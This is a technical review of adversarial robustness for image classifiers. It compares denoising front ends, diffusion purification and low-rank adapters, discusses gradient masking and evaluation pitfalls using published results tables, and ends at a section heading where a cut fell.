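The usual remedy is the straight-through attack, described earlier, which skips the front end on the backward pass. Athalye and Carlini used it on Pixel Deflection, a front end that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%, again with changes of at most 4 colour steps. They also forced a chosen label 97% of the time, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave that label in nine runs out of ten.

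Boytsov and colleagues simplify the attack further. They take the gradient at the attacker's image and not at the front end's output:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ₓ L(f(x), y)

The direction of each step then comes entirely from the bare backbone. This can only work if g changes the image very little.

### A differentiable front end that stops PGD

Boytsov and colleagues found gradient masking with a front end called DnCNN, the convolutional denoiser that Salman and colleagues used for certification. This is surprising because DnCNN has no rounding, compression or randomness, and it has a skip connection, which adds the input to the output and normally helps gradients to flow.

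They trained it adversarially in front of a frozen classifier, with a learning rate of only about one millionth and for at most one epoch (a single pass through the data). Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens of epochs.

They tested the result with AutoAttack, a standard package that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses to score its entries. It combines several attacks:

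- versions of PGD that choose their own step size, with two different loss functions;
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the nearest point where the label changes;
- Square, which ignores gradients and makes random square-shaped changes, keeping those that raise the loss.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A dash means the researchers skipped the attack because plain PGD had already succeeded.

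| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ViT with front end | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 83 | 0 | – | 18 | – |
| ImageNet, ViT with front end | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

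The straight-through attack showed that the ResNet-18 with its front end wasn't robust at all. Judged by PGD alone, it lost three points of accuracy and appeared far more robust than any published classifier. The samples are small (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet), but the gaps are so large that this hardly matters.

A comparison of two PGD attacks also points to gradient masking. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 65% clean accuracy, PGD with true gradients was the stronger attack. It reduced accuracy to 42%, while PGD with gradients estimated from the model's outputs reduced it to 53%. With the front end, PGD with estimated gradients was stronger and cut accuracy from 91% to 5%.

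Boytsov and colleagues also raised the budget ε to 1, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other. Any working attack should then reduce accuracy to about zero, but gradient attacks on models with front ends did not.

The cause of the masking is still unclear. A check for infinite or undefined gradients found none, although the gradients were more extreme than usual. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training rewards the front end for a low loss on the images that PGD produces, which it can achieve either by making the composed network robust or by making PGD fail. With a tiny learning rate and a single epoch, small changes that spoil the gradients may be much easier to find than changes that remove the adversarial inputs.

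### Why a near-identity front end cannot protect the backbone

The front end g left clean accuracy unchanged, apparently because it barely changed the images. That also explains why it gave no protection. Suppose g changes each colour value by at most κ, on both clean and attacked images. If an attacker finds an image for which the classifier f mislabels both the image and every other image within κ of it, g cannot help, because its output is still one of those mislabelled images.

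The two-feature classifier from the discussion of extra layers has weights (1, 10) and a score of 2 at the input (1, 0.1), so an attacker needs to change each feature by 2/11, or about 0.18, to bring the score to zero. A front end that moves each feature by at most κ can restore at most 11κ of the score, so the attacker needs to change each feature by at most 0.18 + κ. If κ is 0.01, the front end raises the required change from about 0.18 to at most about 0.19.

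This argument rules out only front ends whose corrections are much smaller than the attack. A perfect denoiser would also return something close to its input, since it would only have to remove a change of up to 8 colour steps. But its κ would be as large as the attacker's budget, so the bound would no longer predict failure. The success of the straight-through attack suggests that the front end trained by Boytsov and colleagues makes corrections much smaller than the attack.

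### Hiding the weakness from AutoAttack

Square reduced the accuracy of the single CIFAR-10 models to 1%, so a full run of AutoAttack, which includes Square, would have shown that they weren't robust. To counter Square, Boytsov and colleagues used an ensemble of three models and picked one at random for each prediction. Square keeps or rejects a change by comparing the loss before and after it, and the comparison means little if the two losses come from different models.

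Three ResNet-18s without front ends show the effect of randomness alone. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92%, which fell to 76% under Square and 2% under PGD. With front ends added, the ensemble had a clean accuracy of 91% and kept 89% under PGD, 74% under Square and 70% under a combination of Square and AutoAttack's attacks for random models. The straight-through attack reduced its accuracy to 3%.

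The most misleading result came from backbones that already had some adversarial training. The researchers compared AutoAttack with an adaptive attack that creates adversarial images against the backbone alone, then feeds them to the full model. The CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Budget used to train the backbones | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
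| 4/255 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

All the attacks had a budget of 8/255. For comparison, the best RobustBench entry that Boytsov and colleagues cite had 71.1% robust accuracy and 93.3% clean accuracy. The first ensemble in the table has a true robust accuracy of at most about 18%, although it appears to beat that entry's robust accuracy by almost 20 points.

RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning and recommends a version that averages gradients over several random draws. That version leaves out Square, the only attack in the package that worked against the single models.

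AutoAttack can be effective against randomized models. Boytsov and colleagues built another ensemble from three different architectures, trained with a budget of 2/255 and without front ends. Its accuracy was 64% under PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, which is about the average for its members when attacked separately.

### Denoisers in front of a robust classifier

Zhou and colleagues measured how much a denoiser can reduce the robustness of an already robust backbone. They added denoisers to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked the full model with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The denoisers had been trained with a different robust classifier.

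| Front end | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 43.3 |
| APE-G, a generative network that removes perturbations | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Guided denoiser | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| NRP, a self-supervised purifier | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| Jointly trained denoiser | 83.7 | 41.7 |

The guided denoiser reduced the classifier's robustness by more than four-fifths but barely changed its clean accuracy, so testing only on clean images would not reveal the loss.

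Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage partly to training the denoisers on images produced by attacking the classifier alone. When they retrained APE-G and the guided denoiser with their original losses on attacks against the full model, robustness improved but stayed below that of the bare classifier. They also found that under an adaptive attack, the denoiser amplified the perturbation, increasing the average distance from the clean image from 7.5 to 18.7.

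Their own method, joint adversarial training, therefore also trains the denoiser to resist being manipulated. The classifier stays fixed, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Change the image, within the budget, so that the full model's internal features move as far as possible from those of the clean image.
2. Run the changed image through the denoiser and the classifier.
3. Update the denoiser to lower the classification loss, the distance between the attacked and clean features, and the pixel distance to the clean image. The feature term counts most when the classifier gives the true label a low probability.

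Joint training recovers nearly all the lost robustness but adds none. On the classifier used to train the denoisers, the guided denoiser scored 17.4% under AutoAttack (78.2% clean) and the jointly trained one scored 43.3% (79.0% clean). The classifier alone scored 44.1% under AutoAttack. The main benefit of the joint denoiser seems to be about one point of clean accuracy.

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these figures. On the same classifier, the joint denoiser kept 46.1% accuracy under PGD, only three points more than under AutoAttack, whereas Square removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the single models that Boytsov and colleagues trained. Both groups trained a front end against attacks on the full model, but Zhou and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, started with a learning rate thousands of times higher, used extra loss terms and mostly used robust backbones. No experiment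 has separated the effects of these differences.

### Diffusion purification

Since 2022, most work on denoising defences has used diffusion models. The best-known method, DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, adds enough Gaussian noise to the incoming image to mask an adversarial change, then runs the diffusion model's reverse process to remove the noise. The frozen classifier labels the result. Unlike denoised smoothing, DiffPure doesn't take a vote, so it provides no robustness certificate.

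Successive evaluations of DiffPure have reported lower robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) lists the results for CIFAR-10, without the matching clean accuracies. The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with approximate gradients. Two later evaluations reported 46.84%, using PGD with exact gradients averaged over random draws, and 45.83%. A further test, in which the attacker also controlled for the randomness, gave 16.8%.

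The first drop came mainly from the difficulty of computing gradients. Purification can take hundreds of steps, and storing them all to compute an exact gradient takes a lot of memory. DiffPure avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps in reverse while computing the gradient. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, notes that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy.

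Exact gradients still take a lot of computation, so recent papers test few images. Both *NADD* and *Divide and Conquer* (2025) report robust accuracy on 512 images, and *Divide and Conquer* runs PGD for 200 steps and averages over random draws. With 512 images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so small differences between purifiers are weak evidence that one is more robust.

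### How much of the protection is randomness

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the clean originals. The ℓ2 distance between an attacked image and the clean one rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any colour value grew from 8 steps to about 80. Most of this movement depends on the random noise that the purifier adds, which they estimate affects the output about 170 times as much as the attack does.

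They then gave the attacker the same random draw that the defender would use, which turns the purifier into an ordinary deterministic front end. The ImageNet tests used the straight-through attack, and all figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Purifier and budget | Clean | Attack without averaging | Attack averaged over draws | Attack with the draw known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
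| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.2 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

With the draw fixed, clean accuracy was 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on ImageNet, so fixing the draw mainly changes accuracy under attack. The last ImageNet figure for accuracy under attack may still be too high, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues, whose own test appears below, describe the straight-through attack as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. The attack approximates the purifier with the identity function, which is a poor match because a purifier makes large changes to its input.

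The robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise draw comes from compression. Yuezhang and Wei purified many slightly altered versions of one image with the noise fixed, and the ball containing them shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Any change the attacker makes is therefore much smaller by the time it reaches the classifier. On CIFAR-10, increasing purification from 10 to 150 timesteps shrank small changes to 20% of their size instead of 55%, and raised the share of images that withstood the attack from 0.1% to 35.3%. Clean accuracy drops somewhat as the purifier moves images further.

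Yuezhang and Wei attribute the rest of the apparent robustness to gradient masking. They point out that an attack averaged over draws targets an average classifier, while a single draw decides the label. The direction of the averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the direction of the best attack on the actual draw.

Not all of this is masking, because a defender who draws new noise after the image arrives does keep the attacker from knowing the draw. The attacker then has to find one change that works for most draws, and such a change may not exist even when each draw has an adversarial input of its own. The 23.7% therefore comes from a harder test than most services face. But the 59.3% is no safer as an estimate, since the attack behind it may be weak and it doesn't account for attackers who retry.

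Yuezhang and Wei's result also conflicts with *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, where removing the randomness from a diffusion purifier made little difference under PGD. Both results could be right if the deterministic versions differ. Yuezhang and Wei reuse one draw for every image the attacker tries, which gives PGD a stable target. A version that computed its noise from the image would also be deterministic, but its noise would change with every step of the attack.

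### One attack against many purifiers

An attacker may not need gradients through the defender's purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over five draws. They then submitted the resulting images, unchanged, to eight other purifiers: a mean filter, a filter with added noise, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods, including DiffPure. An ordinary frozen ResNet-50 classified the images in every case.

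With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The test used only images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack, so accuracy on them fell from 100% to about 20%. The keyed or secret front ends discussed earlier would have to withstand this sort of attack, because it needs neither the defender's weights nor any queries.

The attacker had the exact classifier, which is a large advantage but a realistic one when the backbone is a public checkpoint. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier can't fully explain the result, because attacks through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, the same kind of attack transferred only 5.8% of the time. But the whole classifier changed between attack and target in that test, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

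### Which failures come from training

Almost none of these front ends were trained against an attack that would have worked on the full model. The autoencoders and the guided denoiser were trained on random noise or on attacks against the classifier alone. Diffusion models like those in the purification tests learn to model images and are normally trained without attacks. Boytsov and colleagues did train their front end on attacks against the full model, but they used PGD, which it learned to defeat. The failures of these front ends are good evidence against these training methods, but much weaker evidence against front ends in general.

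Training the front end against the straight-through attack or a score-based attack could avoid the last problem, because spoiling its gradients would not lower the training loss. Neither Boytsov and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues trained this way.

The near-identity argument is more general because it doesn't depend on training. It implies that a useful front end must make corrections about as large as the attack. But the tests show that attackers can take control of large corrections, as they did with the guided denoiser. Diffusion purifiers make very large corrections but also reduce the attacker's influence, which may be why they keep some robustness even when the attacker knows the random draw.

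Joint adversarial training comes closest to a fair test of what a front end can do, but its result is hard to interpret because the classifier was already 44% robust without the denoiser. Adding the denoiser did not make it more robust. An ordinary frozen backbone starts at 0%. Measuring how far a front end can raise that figure would require a full training run in front of an ordinary classifier, using attacks that remain effective throughout training, followed by tests with gradient, score-based and straight-through attacks.

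## Attack tests of adapters and low-rank updates

Researchers have run full adversarial training on internal adapters inside a non-robust classifier, but have not yet done so for front ends. On CIFAR-10, the best published low-rank updates raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 47%, about one point below the result of training every weight. A later study got much lower figures from nearly the same method, probably because its training settings were different.

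### Training only the new weights

Adversarial training works as before, except that the optimizer changes only the adapters. PGD attacks the adapted network at every step, so the adapters, unlike the guided denoiser, train against attacks on the model that the defender will deploy.

Yuan and colleagues trained this way for 40 epochs, starting from a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet with a new classification layer. On CIFAR-10, the new weights therefore had to learn ten new classes as well as robustness. Plain LoRA adds rank-32 updates to the attention and MLP blocks. Their method, FullLoRA, also adds updates to the patch embedding and the classification head, and it normalizes the input to each update. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an attack budget of 8/255.

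| Trainable weights, ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.8 | 48.3 |
| Plain LoRA | 84.1 | 45.1 |
| LoRA, also in patch embedding and head | 85.6 | 46.3 |
| FullLoRA | 87.2 | 47.0 |
| Existing normalization parameters only | 35.6 | 21.0 |
| Patch embedding only | 41.1 | 15.1 |

More than half of FullLoRA's gain over plain LoRA came from covering more of the network, and the rest from the added normalization. Raising FullLoRA's rank from 8 to 64 multiplied the number of trainable weights by more than seven but improved accuracy under AutoAttack by only two percentage points, from 45.1% to 47.1%.

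The patch-embedding result is also the closest thing here to a test of a front end. Training the patch-embedding matrix directly can reproduce the effect of any linear front end that applies the same correction to every patch, as well as other changes. It still reached only 15.1%, so a linear front end of this kind probably can't do much for an ordinary ViT, though a nonlinear one might do far better.

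### Is a low-rank change too small?

To find out why plain LoRA falls short of full adversarial training, Yuan and colleagues compared the weights of a normally trained ViT and an adversarially trained one. They found the clearest differences in the layer-normalization parameters, which LoRA leaves frozen.

A little algebra shows why low-rank updates might struggle to make up for this. Layer normalization turns each hidden vector into s ⊙ u + b, where u is the standardized vector, s and b are learned scales and offsets, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The next matrix W then computes

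W diag(s) u + W b

If adversarial training changes the scales by Δs, the effective matrix changes by W diag(Δs). For an invertible 768 × 768 matrix W, the rank of that change equals the number of scales that changed. Changing only 768 numbers can therefore produce a rank-768 change, which a rank-32 update can at best approximate.

FullLoRA's extra normalization doesn't remove this limit. The adapted layer computes

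Wx + BA · LN(x)

where LN is the new trainable normalization. Whatever LN does, the added term is a combination of the 32 columns of B. In the query, key and value matrices, x has also just come out of one of the backbone's own normalization layers, so normalizing it again changes little. Yuan and colleagues do report that FullLoRA's weights end up closer than plain LoRA's to those of the fully trained model. But they measured this by merging the new normalization parameters into the backbone's normalization layers, which the network itself doesn't do.

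### A second laboratory gets different numbers

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) reran these methods with the same rank and number of epochs. They also tested DoRA, which learns the size of the weights separately from their direction, and their own method, which trains about 5% of the existing weights. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for a ViT-Base, with clean accuracy in brackets. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

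| Trainable weights | CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wang, Ding and Wang | TinyImageNet, Yuan and colleagues | TinyImageNet, Wang, Ding and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 48.3 (82.8) | 41.2 (85.0) | 22.1 (44.8) | 14.9 (58.8) |
| Plain LoRA | 45.1 (84.1) | 38.6 (79.5) | 18.4 (45.1) | 4.9 (55.5) |
| LoRA with added normalization | 47.0 (87.2) | 39.1 (79.6) | 20.8 (45.3) | 5.7 (56.0) |
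| DoRA | – | 40.3 (80.2) | – | – |
| Selected 5% of weights | – | 41.6 (82.6) | – | 14.3 (54.4) |

In the rerun, the benefit of added normalization nearly disappears. Normalization helps by half a point on CIFAR-10 and by less than a tenth of a point on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and it hurts slightly on CIFAR-10 with two other training losses.

Wang, Ding and Wang attribute LoRA's collapse on TinyImageNet to the low-rank constraint. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the same rank gave 18.4% in Yuan and colleagues' earlier study. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full training and 5 for low-rank updates, whereas Wang, Ding and Wang report a single rate of 0.04.

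Low-rank updates need a higher rate because B starts at zero. If η is the learning rate and G is the gradient for the whole matrix, the first step of full training changes the matrix by −ηG. The first step of LoRA changes it by

−η G AᵀA

which is much smaller when A starts with small entries. Undertrained updates would leave the network close to its original state, with fairly good clean accuracy and little robustness. LoRA's TinyImageNet scores in the rerun look like this. The image sizes differed too, however, so only a new run with a tuned learning rate could settle the matter.

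The selected-weights method works as follows:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and add up the size of each weight's gradient.
2. Mark the 5% of weights with the largest totals in the attention and MLP matrices.
3. Return to the pretrained model and adversarially train only those weights.

The 5% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 68% of the total gradient in a ViT-Base. Training only those weights made that network slightly more robust than training all of them. On a smaller ViT and on Swin-B, another transformer, it gave two to three points less robustness than full training. Wang, Ding and Wang infer from this that robustness depends on a sparse change to the weights rather than a low-rank one.

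Their results fit the idea that a low-rank change is too restrictive, since scattered changes to a matrix usually have high rank. DoRA's rescaling isn't a low-rank change either, and it closed about two-thirds of the gap between LoRA and full training. But sparsity alone didn't help much, since training a random 5% of the weights gave 52% clean accuracy and 12% under PGD, far worse than LoRA. Weights with large gradients also change fastest at a fixed learning rate, which may partly explain why training the selected weights worked better.

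In both studies, plain LoRA was 2.5 to 3 points less robust than full adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A low-rank update therefore seems to achieve most of the robustness of full training. The claim that it can't close the remaining gap is plausible, but the evidence comes from one or two learning rates per method.

### One network with two modes

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, used very small adapters to switch a network between an accurate mode and a robust mode. They trained the whole network, a ViT-B/16, from scratch on clean and attacked ImageNet images together, so the experiment doesn't show what adapters can do for an existing classifier.

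Their loss gives each kind of image its own small set of parameters:

α L( f(x; ψ, φ_clean), y ) + (1 − α) · max over δ of L( f(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv), y )

Here ψ stands for the shared weights, φ_clean and φ_adv for the two sets of adapter parameters, and α for the weight given to clean images.

The idea came from earlier work on normalization, which held that clean and attacked images need separate batch statistics (the means and variances that some normalization layers collect during training). Rebuffi and colleagues found that separate scales and offsets were enough on a ResNet-50. When clean and attacked images shared these too, robust accuracy fell from over 34% to almost zero.

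For the ViT, they also tried separating only the classification token, an extra vector that the network processes alongside the patches. Their ViT classifies from the average of the patch vectors, so this token acts only as a switch. The table gives percentage accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.64 | 0 |
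| Adversarial training | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Clean and attacked images, everything shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Separate normalization parameters, clean mode | 83.63 | 0 |
| Separate normalization parameters, robust mode | 77.65 | 50.02 |
| Separate classification token, clean mode | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Separate classification token, robust mode | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Swapping 768 of a model's 86 million parameters raises its robustness from zero to nearly 50%. The shared weights must already contain what both modes need, and the token selects between them. An ordinary frozen backbone has never learned the robust behaviour, so swapping a few parameters cannot select it. The normalization-only run of Yuan and colleagues supports this. They adversarially trained the same kind of parameters, in similar numbers, in a frozen ViT and reached only 21% on the easier CIFAR-10, although their attack budget was twice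 as large and the network had new classes to learn.

The ImageNet tests of FullLoRA may have used a smaller attack budget than the 8/255 that Yuan and colleagues state. They report accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.4% for full training, 45.2% for FullLoRA and 42.3% for plain LoRA. Rebuffi and colleagues describe their adversarially trained ViT as the state of the art, with 54.15% under a mixture of strong attacks at 4/255, up from a previous best of 47.60%. If the 8/255 budget is correct, full training nearly matched that previous best against attacks twice as large, which would be remarkable. Even if the budget was smaller, the ranking of the three methods could still be right.

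### Losing clean accuracy and getting it back

Freezing the backbone doesn't by itself preserve clean accuracy, because the deployed network uses W₀ + BA, the frozen weights plus the low-rank update. FullLoRA reduced clean accuracy from 98.7% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10, from 85.8% to 74.0% on ImageNet and from 84.9% to 45.3% on TinyImageNet. Full adversarial training reduced it slightly more on all three datasets. Wang, Ding and Wang found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where plain LoRA was more than five points below full training, so adapters have no consistent advantage in clean accuracy.

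Freezing does make the loss reversible. A defender can scale the update by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

W = W₀ + λBA

At λ = 0 this is exactly the original classifier, with its full accuracy and no robustness.

Applying only part of the update makes some inputs to the two-feature classifier used earlier harder to attack and others easier. The classifier's weights are (1, 10), and the full update (0, −10) removes the fragile second feature. With λ = 0.8, the weights become (1, 2). The attacker then needs a change of 0.4 to flip the label of the input (1, 0.1), compared with 0.18 for the original classifier and 1 after the full update. The other positive input, (−0.1, 0.1), which the full update misclassifies, keeps its correct label with a score of 0.1, but a change of 0.03 is enough to flip it, compared with 0.08 originally.

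Rebuffi and colleagues measured this kind of scaling on their two-mode ViT by mixing the adapters:

φ = β φ_clean + (1 − β) φ_adv

As β went from 1 to 0, the model moved smoothly from accurate to robust. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a better trade-off than averaging their parameters, but it takes two passes through the network. Averaging two ViTs trained separately, one on clean images and one on attacked images, reduced both clean and robust accuracy at once. A frozen backbone and its adapted version lie between these cases, since they share their starting weights but didn't train together. Yuan and colleagues tested FullLoRA only at full strength, so it isn't clear how smoothly accuracy and robustness would change between W₀ and W₀ + BA.

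Switching the adapters off gives full clean accuracy only on images that the defender already trusts. A company could switch them off for its own photographs and leave them on for public uploads. If it uses a detector to make this choice for each image, the detector becomes part of the composed network, and an attacker can try to fool it as well.

### Adapters without adversarial training

Adapters trained on ordinary images don't make a model robust. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tuned a ViT-Base for new tasks with seven methods, including LoRA, bottleneck adapters and full fine-tuning. They tested its robustness repeatedly during training, using 15-step PGD attacks with a budget of only 1/255. On Caltech256, a 256-class photo dataset, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while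 clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. They suggest that the network first adapts its general features to the task and later learns features that predict well but are easily disrupted by attacks.

Each method's score is the area under a curve drawn through the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy it reached at any point in training. A larger area means a better trade-off between the two.

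| Trained weights | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|
| Biases only (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| All weights | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Compact adapters (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Li and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that methods that change the attention layers tend to balance accuracy and robustness better. On Caltech256, LoRA and bottleneck adapters did worse than full fine-tuning, and training only the biases did almost as well as the best method. A defender can't assume that either kind of adapter keeps whatever robustness the backbone had. The tests also used an attack budget of 1/255, so they give little evidence about resistance to the larger attacks used elsewhere.

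### Do these tests avoid the faults of the front-end tests?

An internal adapter is part of the model, so running PGD on the deployed model automatically includes the adapter. This avoids the common mistake of leaving a separate stage out of the attack.

The main results also show few signs of gradient masking. FullLoRA's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 51.5% under PGD to 47.0% under AutoAttack, almost the same drop as for full adversarial training. By contrast, the denoisers that seemed robust under PGD in tests by Boytsov and colleagues lost nearly all their accuracy under Square, which is part of AutoAttack. FullLoRA kept 59.5% accuracy under an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so true gradients were more useful to the attacker, as expected when gradients aren't masked.

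Yuan and colleagues also report 47.7% under BPDA, the general form of the straight-through attack. This result adds little evidence of robustness, because a ViT with low-rank updates has no obvious component that lacks useful gradients.

Training against weak attacks can produce a model that defeats those attacks without becoming robust. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained their two-mode ViT with single-step attacks, the robust mode scored 0% under 40-step PGD. Training with two-step attacks was enough to avoid this. The denoiser of Boytsov and colleagues had similarly learned to defeat PGD without becoming robust. Rebuffi and colleagues also attribute a disagreement with earlier work to the strength of the attack. One type of shared normalization had seemed to stay robust under an attack aimed at a chosen wrong label, but it failed when the attacker could aim for any wrong label.

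*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) contains a clearer example of a test that makes a defense look stronger than it is. The paper uses UniBind, a model that turns images, sound, thermal pictures and other inputs into vectors in one shared space and picks the class with the closest vector. The researchers froze UniBind's encoders and trained a small network, the projection head, between the encoder and the class vectors, sometimes with rank-8 updates inside the head. They prepared the attacked training examples in advance.

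On thermal images with two classes, person and background, the head without LoRA had a clean accuracy of 74.5%. Its accuracy under attack was 93.0% at a budget of 2/255, 97.6% at 4/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget or exceed clean accuracy, as these figures do, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make any smaller change, or none at all.

A likely explanation is that the test images came from attacks on the original encoder. With only two classes, such an attack pushes every image towards the other class, and a head trained on similar images can learn to reverse that shift. An attack on the encoder and head together might succeed easily. The test would then have the same flaw as front-end evaluations that attack only the frozen model, except that here the trained part comes after the frozen model instead of before it.

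The results on ordinary photographs look more believable but much less impressive. On ImageNet at 8/255, the best head raised accuracy from 0.3% to 5.3%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The gain may be small partly because a head placed after the encoder can't separate two images that the encoder has already mapped to the same vector. Adding LoRA to the head often preserved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. For sound recordings, it raised clean accuracy from 40.1% to 70.5% but cut accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 2.3%.

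Other groups apply adversarially trained low-rank updates more widely. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) uses them to adapt CLIP to new tasks from a few examples, varying the attacks as training proceeds. *Elytra* (2025) uses them as security patches for vision models.

### The missing matched experiment

No published study seems to have trained a front end and an internal adapter end to end on the same frozen backbone, with the same data, number of trainable weights and attacks. Comparing results across papers can't replace such a test, because FullLoRA started from a backbone with no robustness, whereas the jointly trained denoiser of Zhou and colleagues, the closest equivalent among front ends, mostly ran in front of classifiers that were already robust.

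A fair experiment could start from a ViT-Base already trained normally on CIFAR-10, so that neither method has to learn the classes. Each method would get about five million trainable weights, roughly the number in FullLoRA. The front end would add a correction to the image that starts at zero, and the low-rank updates would start with B = 0, so both models would begin as the same classifier. Training would use the label loss on attacks against the complete model, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

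A few more models would help to explain any difference.

| Trained weights | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Front end only | Measures what changes to the image can achieve |
| Low-rank updates in every layer | Measures what changes inside the model can achieve |
| Low-rank updates in the first few layers | Tests whether depth matters |
| Half the weights in each place | Tests whether the two methods complement each other |
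| All backbone weights | Gives the usual reference point |

The evaluation should include AutoAttack with Square, the straight-through attack, an attack with gradients estimated from the outputs, and a run with an unlimited budget. With all 10,000 test images, each score has a margin of error of about one point. Several training runs per method would show how much the results vary by chance. Comparing models at matched clean accuracy would prevent either method from gaining robustness through a larger loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

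If updates in every layer outperformed the front end but updates in only the first few layers did not, access to the deeper layers would probably explain the advantage. If the early updates also outperformed the front end, the more likely cause would be that a front end must pass an image to the backbone. A convolutional front end reuses each weight across the whole image, so it may also need far more computation for the same number of weights. The experiment would therefore need a second round with computation held equal.

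## Parameters and computation

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to running time, although papers on internal adapters often use it to compare methods. Low-rank updates train far fewer parameters than other methods, and they can run without adding any arithmetic. But a convolutional denoiser with only half a million weights needs more arithmetic per photograph than the ViT-B/16 it feeds. In adversarial training, cutting the number of trained weights a thousandfold saves very little computation.

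### Trained parameters on one backbone

Fu and Wang give these counts for a ViT-B/16 with 86.6 million parameters.

| What the defender trains | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|
| SUNet denoiser | 99.7 |
| All backbone weights | 86.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 52.5 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 3.39 |
| Prompts, 100 per layer | 0.929 |
| DnCNN denoiser | 0.558 |
| Rank-2 updates | 0.081 |

The figure for the low-rank updates is simple to reproduce. A rank-2 update to a 768 × 768 matrix has 2 × (768 + 768) = 3,072 weights. Updating the query and value matrices in all 12 layers takes 24 of these, or 73,728 weights. A new classification layer for the ten CIFAR-10 classes adds 768 × 10 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 81,418 parameters.

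The parameter count for the prompts can be calculated the same way. Each of the 12 layers has 100 vectors of 768 numbers, for a total of 921,600, and the classification layer brings this to 929,290. The DnCNN figure is consistent with 17 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels, which have 556,416 filter weights and about 1,900 normalization parameters.

The classification layer is much larger on ImageNet, where 1,000 classes need 769,000 parameters. Jang and colleagues report 0.9 million trainable parameters for their rank-4 updates, but the updates account for only 147,456. The classification layer makes up the other 84%, so the count mostly reflects the number of classes.

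Fu and Wang conclude that their three kinds of add-on need 1,000 times fewer trained parameters than diffusion denoisers and ten times fewer than DnCNN, but their table doesn't support this. The rank-2 updates come closest, with about 650 times fewer than diffusion denoisers and 7 times fewer than DnCNN. The prompts and bottleneck adapters both have more trained parameters than DnCNN.

The entry for the diffusion denoiser is also misleading. Carlini and colleagues downloaded that model and trained nothing, so a defender who copies them has no parameters to train and needs no computation for training. Other people had already trained the denoiser, as they had the backbone.

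### Arithmetic per image

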